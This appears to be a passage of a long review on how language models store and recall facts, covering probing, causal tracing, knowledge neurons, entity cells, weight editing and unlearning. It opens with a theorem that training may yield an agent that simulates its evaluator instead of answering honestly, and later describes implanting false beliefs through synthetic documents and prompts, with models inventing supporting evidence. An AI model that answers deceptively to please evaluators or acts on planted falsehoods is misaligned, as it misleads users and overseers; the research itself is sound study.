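1. the reward depends only on the agent's answers and on the evaluator's best guess about the truth;
2. the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations;
3. the training strategy has no preference among agents that are fully capable in the training situations.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an agent that answers honestly. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator, because training rewards doing so. This second result requires further technical conditions, such as that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

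The result assumes that the agent and the evaluator share the same list of variables, that every question is unambiguous, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. These assumptions make the trainers' problem easier, so they don't weaken the result.

The third numbered assumption is the most open to question. Actual training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others that score equally well, and they may tend towards honest ones. The theorem shows that good feedback on behaviour can't by itself guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is.

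Friedl and colleagues leave open whether feedback from interpretability could help, so the theorem doesn't apply to probes. But training a probe only on sentences that people can label creates a similar ambiguity. Truth and "what people would call true" coincide on all of those sentences, so the probe may pick up either. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model, though, so if the model represents the two properties separately, a better method could still find both.

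### What a probe result implies about storage

Suppose a truth probe passes its control tasks, works on negated sentences and generalises to new subjects. This would show that the model's activations distinguish true sentences from false ones when the model processes them. That finding is compatible with all four views of what it is for a model to know a fact.

Probing would not help decide whether traces are discrete or distributed. Both of the two-neuron networks pair France with Paris and Italy with Rome, but only the first gives each fact its own neuron. A linear probe can tell France from Italy perfectly in either network, with w = (1, −1) in the first and w = (0, 1) in the second.

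The shared-structure view gets more support from a positive result. If a probe trained on one wording of a fact also works on quite different wordings, the activations for those wordings have something in common, as we would expect if the model's answers have a common cause. But separate mechanisms could still produce similar activations, or the model might not use the shared feature, and only an intervention can rule out these possibilities.

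A positive probing result is evidence about how the model produces its responses, so it doesn't count against the disposition-only view and gives it little support. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which map internal states onto beliefs and desires are too fragile to show whether a model has any, and that interpretability has to be grounded in behaviour. The failures under negation support the first claim, though some later probes were more robust.

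Negative results are harder to interpret. The probe may have been applied to the wrong layer or the wrong token. For example, a person's name may be the wrong token to probe in a model that learned only one fixed biography of each person. Or the activations may carry the information in a form that no linear probe can read. If the model answers a question correctly, its activation at the last position must carry the answer by the final layer, because the output is computed from that activation alone. A probe's failure at an earlier layer of such a model therefore doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights.

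A trace may exist even when the probe fails and the model gets the answer wrong. The amnesic mice kept a state that light could activate but the chamber could not, and Hopfield's overloaded network responded differently to patterns it could no longer recall. A failed probe is therefore not evidence against either kind of trace, and the disposition-only view makes no prediction that a failed probe could refute. If probes trained on one wording fail on others at every layer, that is some evidence against the shared-structure view, because the simplest kind of common cause would produce a pattern shared across wordings. But the model might still connect the wordings in a way that a linear probe misses.

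## Switching parts off and on: which components recall depends on

A probe can find a pattern in a model's activations that the model never uses, so to learn what recall depends on, researchers change one part of the model while it runs and see what happens to its answer. Neuroscientists do something similar with tagged cells in mice, but researchers can change any number in a language model and repeat the run exactly.

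### One prompt, several runs

A good model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces one component's output with zeros and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 90% to 30%, the component was contributing to the answer. But if the component doesn't normally output zeros, later layers receive an unusual input, which may cause part of the fall, so some experimenters use the component's average output instead.

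Activation patching replaces the output with one recorded on another run, as in the test that swaps activations between prompts about France and Germany. Causal tracing is a version of patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records every activation.
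2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the clean activation. The model computes everything after that as usual.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run. The noise then has a total effect of 80 percentage points, and the restored activation has an indirect effect of 40 points. Repeating the restored run for each token and layer shows where a clean activation raises the probability of "Seattle" most.

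Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring a single activation helped most at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where it recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only an MLP layer's output at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's output recovered 1.6.

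A clean activation at "Needle" might help only because it tells later layers which building the prompt is about. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored an activation while holding the MLP outputs at the same token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. So the name alone isn't enough. The middle MLP layers have to process it, and after that the activation can lead to "Seattle" without their help. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall what the model has learned about a subject and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. (They went on to test this by rewriting the weights of one such layer.)

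### Influence, necessity, sufficiency and storage

When researchers say that they have "localised" a fact, they may mean that they have found a component that stores it, or one that is necessary for recalling it, sufficient for recalling it, or able to influence recall. Opening a text file on a computer illustrates the differences. The power cable is necessary for opening the file but holds none of its text. Double-clicking a shortcut is sufficient to open the file if the rest of the machine works, but the shortcut holds only the file's address. If there are two copies of the file and the machine uses the second when the first is missing, each copy stores the text but neither is necessary. The cable, the shortcut and the copies can all influence whether the text appears on the screen.

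Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for an answer, and patching tests whether an activation is sufficient for it, given everything else in the model. Neither tests storage directly. A component stores the location of the Space Needle only if its weights hold information that makes the answer "Seattle" rather than another city.

### Neurons as memories

Most early claims about where models keep facts concerned MLP neurons. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each neuron's key and value vectors work as a small memory, with the value favouring certain next words. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. For example, a neuron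 in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television programmes.

These patterns are not facts, and the values matched them only loosely. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the word that followed the neuron's top example at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron. Even if each neuron is a memory, the model's prediction usually comes from many of them together.

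Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to particular facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they gradually raised its activation from zero to its normal value a and added up the resulting changes in the probability P of "Dublin". With all other neurons left alone, this sum comes to

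score = P(a) − P(0)

or the probability that the model would lose if that one neuron were off. For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored highly on most of about nine different wordings.

This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, but Dai and colleagues adjusted what counted as "most" until the average was between two and five, so we can't learn much about BERT from that number. Setting the chosen neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The score picks out neurons whose removal lowers that probability, so the 29% drop is weaker evidence than it looks.

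Comparing facts gives better evidence. Pairs of facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of only 0.09 neurons, while pairs with the same relation shared 1.23. Some of these neurons may therefore have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin. A cut of 29% also leaves most of the answer's probability in place, so BERT could usually still support the answer without these neurons.

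Niu and colleagues objected in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) that the same methods could change how a model handles linguistic patterns such as grammatical agreement. They accepted that MLP weights store complex patterns but denied that these amount to knowledge. The finding shows that the methods aren't specific to facts, but a network could store facts and grammar in the same way, so it doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere.

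In 2024, Yuheng Chen and colleagues found that for many facts, the neurons identified depend on how the question is worded. Dai and colleagues had assumed that all wordings of a fact share the same knowledge neurons and discarded any that weren't shared, so their results couldn't show how many neurons differed between wordings. If Chen and colleagues are right, any common cause of the answers to every wording of these facts must be something other than a small set of neurons.

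### Do knowledge neurons only direct traffic?

A more radical objection is that knowledge neurons hold no facts at all. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million weights). He had already identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons that seemed to control general adjustments to its predictions, such as making common words like "the" more likely. When he applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from this group, and eight neurons appeared for almost every prompt. If the top neurons stored specific facts, such as Paris, Berlin or the chemical symbol for gold, they should have differed from prompt to prompt.

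Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which affect where drivers go without containing the destinations. He also tested the layer's own contribution on 15 countries, and the right capital was never among its top ten words. The capitals the model got right must have come from some other part of it.

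The rise of 8 points is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' definition, under which a neuron scores high only if removing it lowers the probability of the answer. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the size of their effect in either direction, or the neurons may behave differently when he removes all 20 together. In describing his method, he also doesn't mention keeping only the neurons that recur across wordings of one fact, which Dai and colleagues did to try to exclude general-purpose neurons.

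This is one unreviewed study of one layer in a very small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The last layer is also unlikely to be where facts are stored if, as causal tracing suggests, the model has recalled the relevant information much earlier. Still, his results clearly show neurons that strongly influence factual answers but have no apparent connection to any particular fact.

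### From subject to answer in three stages

Knowing which parts matter doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tried to follow the information through the model. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple".

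They first blocked attention from the last token to the subject, a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation, here ownership, therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

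Geva and colleagues next looked at what the subject's activation contains by the time the last token draws on it. They converted the activation into a ranking of words, as the model does after its final layer, and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The proportion rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row at this token reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLP layers thus add many associations to the subject, whatever the question is. The conversion into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, and a related word on the list doesn't show that the model holds a definite fact about the subject.

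Finally, the model must retrieve the right association. In 68% of prompts, attention's contribution to the last token in at least one layer had the correct answer as its top word. Just before that, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer. Some heads held hundreds of such links.

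On this account, recalling who owns Beats Music depends on early MLP layers that add associations to the subject's representation and on later attention heads that select one of them. Both could hold part of the information, and removing either could prevent the correct answer. This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' results, because causal tracing tests where restoring a clean activation can recover an answer, while blocking attention tests when information moves.

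The components that recall depends on also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families. It confirmed that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but found that attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Neurons for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that correspond to a person, place or thing rather than to a single fact. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They searched seven models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, for cells that match 200 well-known entities.

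For Donald Trump, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They measured how far each activation was from its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts, then gave each neuron the score

score = mean² / standard deviation

across the prompts about Trump. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 12 scores only 12. The method thus favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently, and the neuron with the highest score is the candidate.

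The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. The model's top neuron for Barack Obama usually stayed the same when Yona and colleagues misspelled his name, as did its top neuron for Paris when they wrote the name in several scripts.

To test whether recall depends on a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers down to −3. With Obama's cell at −3, a score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 had this selective effect. They present this as evidence that the cells are necessary, but multiplying by −3 makes a cell subtract three times what it would normally add, whereas switching it off would only remove its contribution. A model might recall the facts well without the cell and still fail when the cell's contribution is reversed, so the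 result is better evidence of selective influence than of necessity.

They also tested whether switching on a cell is enough for recall. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X an activation averaged over many entities. Then they set one entity's cell to a high value. They asked two questions about each of the 131 entities and counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions. With the real name in the question, the model succeeded on 109 of the 262 questions. When X replaced the name in those 109, the model succeeded 63.3% of the time with the right cell, and 1.8% of the time with either another entity's cell or the average activation alone. Switching on a single neuron recovered answers for 41 of 79 entities, and switching on up to five recovered answers for 42.

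This result is striking, but the figure may be inflated because Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity and reported the best. The strongest moved the cell 200 times as far from its average as the entity's name normally would. As with stimulating a mouse's hippocampus with a laser, the injection may produce recall in a way that never happens naturally.

Effects were weaker in most other models. The table counts an entity as recovered if injecting up to five neurons brought the probability of the right answer to at least 30% of its level with the real name, and clearly above its level in the controls.

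| Model | Entities with a selective cell, out of 200 | Of these, entities recovered by injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Further training to follow instructions hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's cells, and 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the candidates were still mostly in early layers, but the causal evidence was weaker. In OLMo-7B, injection worked well, but suppressing a cell also affected recall about the control entity.

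The clearest cells are MLP neurons in a Qwen model, although attention seemed to matter more for recall in that family. Both findings can hold if an early neuron identifies the subject and attention then does much of the work of finding the answer.

### Holding a fact or giving access to it

When Obama's cell is active, it adds a single vector to the residual stream. That vector could already combine codes for his wife, birthplace and party, like the embeddings that Ravfogel and colleagues found in models trained on invented facts. Or it could only mark the subject as Obama, with later layers supplying those facts. The injection experiment would give the same result either way.

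Yona and colleagues favour the second reading, that the cells give access to facts held elsewhere. This fits with the cells being in the first few layers, because Geva and colleagues found that models keep adding associations to a subject well after those layers. A more direct test would be to inject a cell while freezing the later MLP outputs at the same token, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. If the model could still name Obama's wife, her name would have to come from the cell's own output or from attention.

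If the cells only give access to a memory, they resemble the hippocampal index that Andonovski proposes. Mayford's warning that cells can trigger a memory without containing it also applies here.

An entity cell is also fairly close to what Evans meant by a speaker's disposition for "Ben", a single state that underlies many responses, so that they should all fail together. The results from Qwen2.5-7B give some support to this shared-structure view, although they rest on only two questions per entity. They give less support to discrete traces of facts. If each fact had its own trace, a model could lose the name of Obama's wife and keep his birthplace, but suppressing a cell for everything about Obama can't show that.

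Some cells may not be specific to one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end with the same word, and Yona and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, so these cells may partly track a word. That can't be true of all cells, since the cell for the FBI was the same whether the prompt used the initials or the full name.

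A cell that only gives access could still be part of a trace, because training produced it and it helps cause recall of what the model learned. But if the model could learn a new fact about Obama without any change to the Obama cell, the rest of that fact's trace would have to be elsewhere.

### Switching off experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies two such models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routers choose 8 of 128 experts in each layer.

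Models often answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. The researchers therefore asked each question in 12, 31 or 42 languages and looked for experts that the router relied on more when the answer was right. To avoid experts that do general work, they ignored the first and last few layers, subtracted each language's average and excluded experts that ranked highly for many questions. They then switched off up to 25 of the remaining experts for each question and asked it again. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

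| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

On average, this meant switching off about 20 of 5,760 experts in the first model and 17 of 6,144 in the second. The comparison with another question's experts matters most because it shows that the effect is largely specific to the question. In GLM-4.5-Air, 69 of 381 questions became unanswerable in every language, which suggests that translations of a question often share a cause.

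Bandarkar and colleagues describe the experts as necessary but not sufficient, since encouraging the router to use them more did not improve the answers. But more than half of the correct answers survived when the experts were switched off, so the experts were not strictly necessary for those. The models may have had another way to reach the answer. This is supported by the fact that switching off experts also turned 3–4% of wrong answers into right ones, more than Bandarkar and colleagues would expect from ordinary variation between runs. An expert could therefore hold a fact even if the model still answers correctly without that expert, since the fact could also be stored elsewhere.

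Experts are also much larger than neurons. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has roughly 5 million weights, and 17 of them have about 80 million. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an expert stores a fact or helps retrieve it in some other way.

Their method also works only for facts that a model gets wrong in some languages, which tend to be obscure. It identifies experts by comparing the model's successes with its failures, so it can't find any for the capital of France if the model can name it in every language. Switching off experts was also much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages.

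## Editing and erasing facts in the weights

Switching off a neuron or an expert affects one run but doesn't change the model's weights. To test whether a lasting state holds a fact, researchers can edit the weights. Meng and colleagues did this after causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. If those layers hold what the model has learned about a subject, editing one of them should change a fact the model has learned.

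### The rank-one edit

An MLP layer ends with a matrix W, whose columns are the value vectors of its neurons. If k is the list of all the neurons' activations at one token, the layer's output there is Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as an associative memory, in which k is the key for a subject and Wk is what the layer recalls about it. (This key is a list of activations, whereas the key vector of a single neuron consists of weights.) Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

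1. It finds the subject's key, k′. The model reads "The Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the activations at the last token of the name.
2. It searches for a value, v′, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as the same sort of thing.
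3. It replaces W with a new matrix,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying W′ by k′ gives exactly v′. Multiplying it by another subject's key, k, gives the old output plus a share of the same change:

share = (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

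Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the keys for two Seattle landmarks are (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for the Smith Tower. Without C, the Smith Tower's share would be 0.6, so moving the Space Needle to Paris would also move the Smith Tower more than halfway there. If we calculate C from these two keys, C⁻¹k′ is (1, −0.75). This is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so the share is 0 and the Smith Tower stays in Seattle. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has neurons, so an edit will disturb at least some of the others.

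This partly answers Robins's objection about similar memories, because we can change either fact alone even though their keys overlap. But it doesn't show what each experience contributed.

### A physicist becomes a doctor

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The edited model then wrote that he had collaborated with a fellow physician and, given another prompt, that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

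They repeated this with 7,500 false statements, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the true one. This happened in 100% of cases for the original prompt and 96.4% for rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. The new answer's average lead fell from 98 percentage points on the original prompt to 63 on rewordings, so the edit carried over less completely than the success rates suggest. Editing through Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons only raised the share of cases in which the false answer was more probable from 22% to 29%.

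ROME edits a fact in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't carry over to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. If the model stored the fact as one item with three parts, a single edit should be enough. ROME's edit is closer to a rule about what to output when the Space Needle comes up. After the edit to Curie, the model also produced the claim that he invented a vaccine, which nothing in the edit implied. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models generate plausible new details that have no basis in evidence.

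### Editing a fact away from where tracing found it

Meng and colleagues also found that, on average, edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at nine layers. For many facts, tracing identified layers well outside the range that people usually edit.

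Where tracing located a fact made almost no difference to how well editing worked. ROME closed at least 96% of the possible gap in probability at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, edits worked very slightly worse for facts that tracing located there.

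ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and their success varied much more. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation, and that was on an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing.

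An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 5 adds the vector S, for Seattle, to the residual stream, and an experimenter edits layer 10 to add 3P, for Paris. The model now answers "Paris", but layer 5 still adds S, and the weights that produced the old answer are unchanged.

A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights can control an answer, but not that they held the old one. It also shows that a model can gain a fact without much change to its other answers, which is half of what functional discreteness requires. It doesn't show whether the fact it overrode was also separate. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry a fact during recall, since Hase and colleagues found only that this doesn't tell anyone where to edit. Some later users of ROME skip the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing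 models' moral judgments, applies ROME at a layer preset by an editing toolkit.

### Does the rest of the model's knowledge follow?

Anyone who learns that vipers are vertebrates can conclude that they have brains, but not that they are venomous. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, proposed using such examples to test edits. After a model is updated to say that vipers are vertebrates, its answer about brains should change to match, and its answer about venom should stay the same. Their models, which had about 100 million weights, were only partly consistent even before editing. When they changed one answer at a time and recorded which others changed with it, they found many dependencies that made no sense.

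In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues called the consequences of an edit its "ripple effects" and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. The right consequences aren't always clear. For example, editing a model to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't determine whether a year on Earth would be a different length or something else would keep it the same.

Editing methods have since improved in other ways. MEMIT, by Meng and others, spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts each weight change to directions that preserve the outputs for a sample of other knowledge. Both methods make edits less damaging to other facts, which is a different goal from updating what the model outputs about the consequences of an edited fact.

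In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaEdit a much harder test of consequences. In one example, the model was meant to come to believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers then asked, without mentioning this claim, for things that depend on it, such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery's kitchen, or an estimate of its maintenance budget. AlphaEdit consistently did poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of answers.

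The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes single associations between a subject and an answer. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories, so they broke each story into sentences and used AlphaEdit on each one. Their results show that a collection of such edits doesn't produce a well-connected belief, but leave open how well AlphaEdit would handle a simple fact and its most immediate consequences.

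### Facts implanted with documents

Training the model on documents written as if the false fact were true worked best in these tests. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used a language model to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The third method was a prompt asserting the fact, the most convincing of 20 prompts that another model wrote.

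They tested 24 false facts on three measures of what they call belief depth. The first, generality, covers tasks like the oven code. Both prompting and synthetic documents did well on this measure, except with the most blatant falsehoods.

To test how robust the beliefs were, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Beliefs implanted by prompting often collapsed, but most of those implanted by training on synthetic documents survived. When they made a different model reason for longer before answering, its implanted beliefs hardly changed.

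Their third measure was whether the model's activations represent the implanted fact in the same way as ordinary truths. Truth probes trained on general knowledge mostly classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim was implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, using a mixture of implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and statements they had not implanted. It distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from truths but failed on the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the model's training data ended.

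A probe's success here doesn't prove disbelief, because synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the stricter probe may have detected a side effect of this difference.

The documents succeed where single-sentence edits fail partly because they are based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact holds, with supporting reasons and some of its consequences. A consequence that the model seemed to infer may therefore have been in its training documents. But the model also used the facts when writing code, which is very unlike those documents, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the description. Varied biographies had a similar benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

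Even training on synthetic documents left some models in between believing and not believing. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with Ellen and her Spanish nouns, a representationalist could say that the model had stored both laws, and these tests don't rule that out.

### A belief-like response without a stored fact

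Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted to make a model believe false facts, as training on synthetic documents can, without retraining it for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. Then they put new false facts in that part of the prompt. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source.

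The original model did this on 9% of simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented supporting evidence and dismissed the truth as outdated. When a user pushed back, it conceded more easily than a model trained on one particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These were common when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, a false fact in the marked place produced about as many of them as a true one. This is some evidence that the trained model didn't reject the false facts, though a model could reject a claim without those words appearing in the translation.

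These new facts appear only in the prompt, so the weights contain no trace of them. Training gave the model a general disposition to treat whatever appears there as known. Some behaviour that we would take as a sign of a stored belief can therefore come from an occurrent state that disappears with the prompt.

Implanting a fact with documents changes a model deeply, but the change isn't very specific, which the measures of depth don't capture. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact got worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. The model trained on many facts with prompts kept most of this ability. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in either case.

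### Isolating an "AI engram"

*AI Engram* tries to calculate which part of the weights to remove. The method starts with a set of target inputs that involve the memory and a set of reference inputs that don't. For each layer, it looks for a part of the weights, W⁺, that meets versions of the four neuroscientific criteria.

| Criterion | Constraint on W⁺ |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Adding or subtracting W⁺ should not change the layer's output for reference inputs. |
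| Reactivation | W⁺ should reproduce the layer's internal response to target inputs, and not just the network's final answer. |
| Sufficiency | Adding W⁺ to the weights from before learning should give the response from after learning. |
| Necessity | Subtracting W⁺ from the weights from after learning should give the response from before. |

No W⁺ will usually meet all of these perfectly, so the researchers minimise the total error. If ΔW is the change that learning made, the best compromise is ΔWΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†. Here Σ⁺ is the sum of xxᵀ over the target inputs to the layer, Σ⁻ is the same sum over the reference inputs, and † marks a kind of inverse that ignores directions no input uses. They then treat the network as having started from nothing and replace ΔW with the trained weights W:

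W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

In the simplest case, this filters each input direction. If target inputs account for nine tenths of the activity in a direction and reference inputs for one tenth, W⁺ reproduces nine tenths of the layer's response to that direction. To erase the memory, the researchers subtract W⁺, or a multiple of it, from W.

In the first tests, on image networks, removing one class of images from a network that recognises 100 classes lowered its accuracy on closely related classes by an average of 0.8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the other classes.

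The test on a language model used Llama-3.2-1B, which had been trained on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. The task was to erase a tenth of that material. Exact memorisation measures how much of the original wording the model still reproduces, scaled so that a model that never saw the material scores 0 and the model before erasure scores 1. The overall score combines forgetting, general usefulness and privacy. Privacy is high if the model treats the erased text as a model that never saw it would.

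| Method | How it changes the weights | Exact memorisation (lower is better) | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engram | One calculation | 0.028 | 0.645 | 0.818 |
| UCE | One calculation | 0.135 | 0.418 | 0.659 |
| AltPO | Repeated training | 0.095 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| NPO | Repeated training | 0.095 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| SimNPO | Repeated training | 0.104 | 0.923 | 0.945 |

AI Engram has the lowest memorisation and takes about two minutes, but the iterative methods are clearly better overall. The privacy score matters most for the question of traces because it shows that the model still responded to the erased text differently from a model that had never learned it, even though it could recite hardly any of it. The score doesn't show whether the erasure removed too little or too much.

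### Does the method find a trace?

The formula uses the trained weights and two sets of inputs that the experimenter chooses, but no record of how the model learned anything. Someone could choose target inputs about a town that never appeared in training, and the formula would still return a W⁺, because the model processes those inputs too. Two of Hopfield's networks can have identical weights even though only one learned a particular pattern, and the formula would give the same result for both. The formula picks out part of the basis for a response, which may or may not be a trace.

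In the Llama experiment, the researchers had a record of what training on TOFU changed, because they had the weights from before and after. Subtracting the whole difference would restore a model that had never learned the invented facts, so the difference must contain whatever traces that training left. But when the researchers replaced W with this difference in their formula, exact memorisation rose from 0.028 to 0.617 and the overall score fell to 0.446.

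They attribute this failure to the formula, which handles each layer separately and so ignores how a change to one layer alters the inputs to the next. That may be correct, and the failure doesn't show that the difference lacks traces. It does suggest that the method succeeds partly by cutting into what the model learned in its earlier, general training. The researchers say that they identify a separable function of the trained network and don't reconstruct what learning changed. They keep the word "engram" because the parts meet the four criteria. For Llama, however, they tested only removal. They didn't add W⁺ to a model without the facts to see whether it would then know them, so sufficiency remains untested there.

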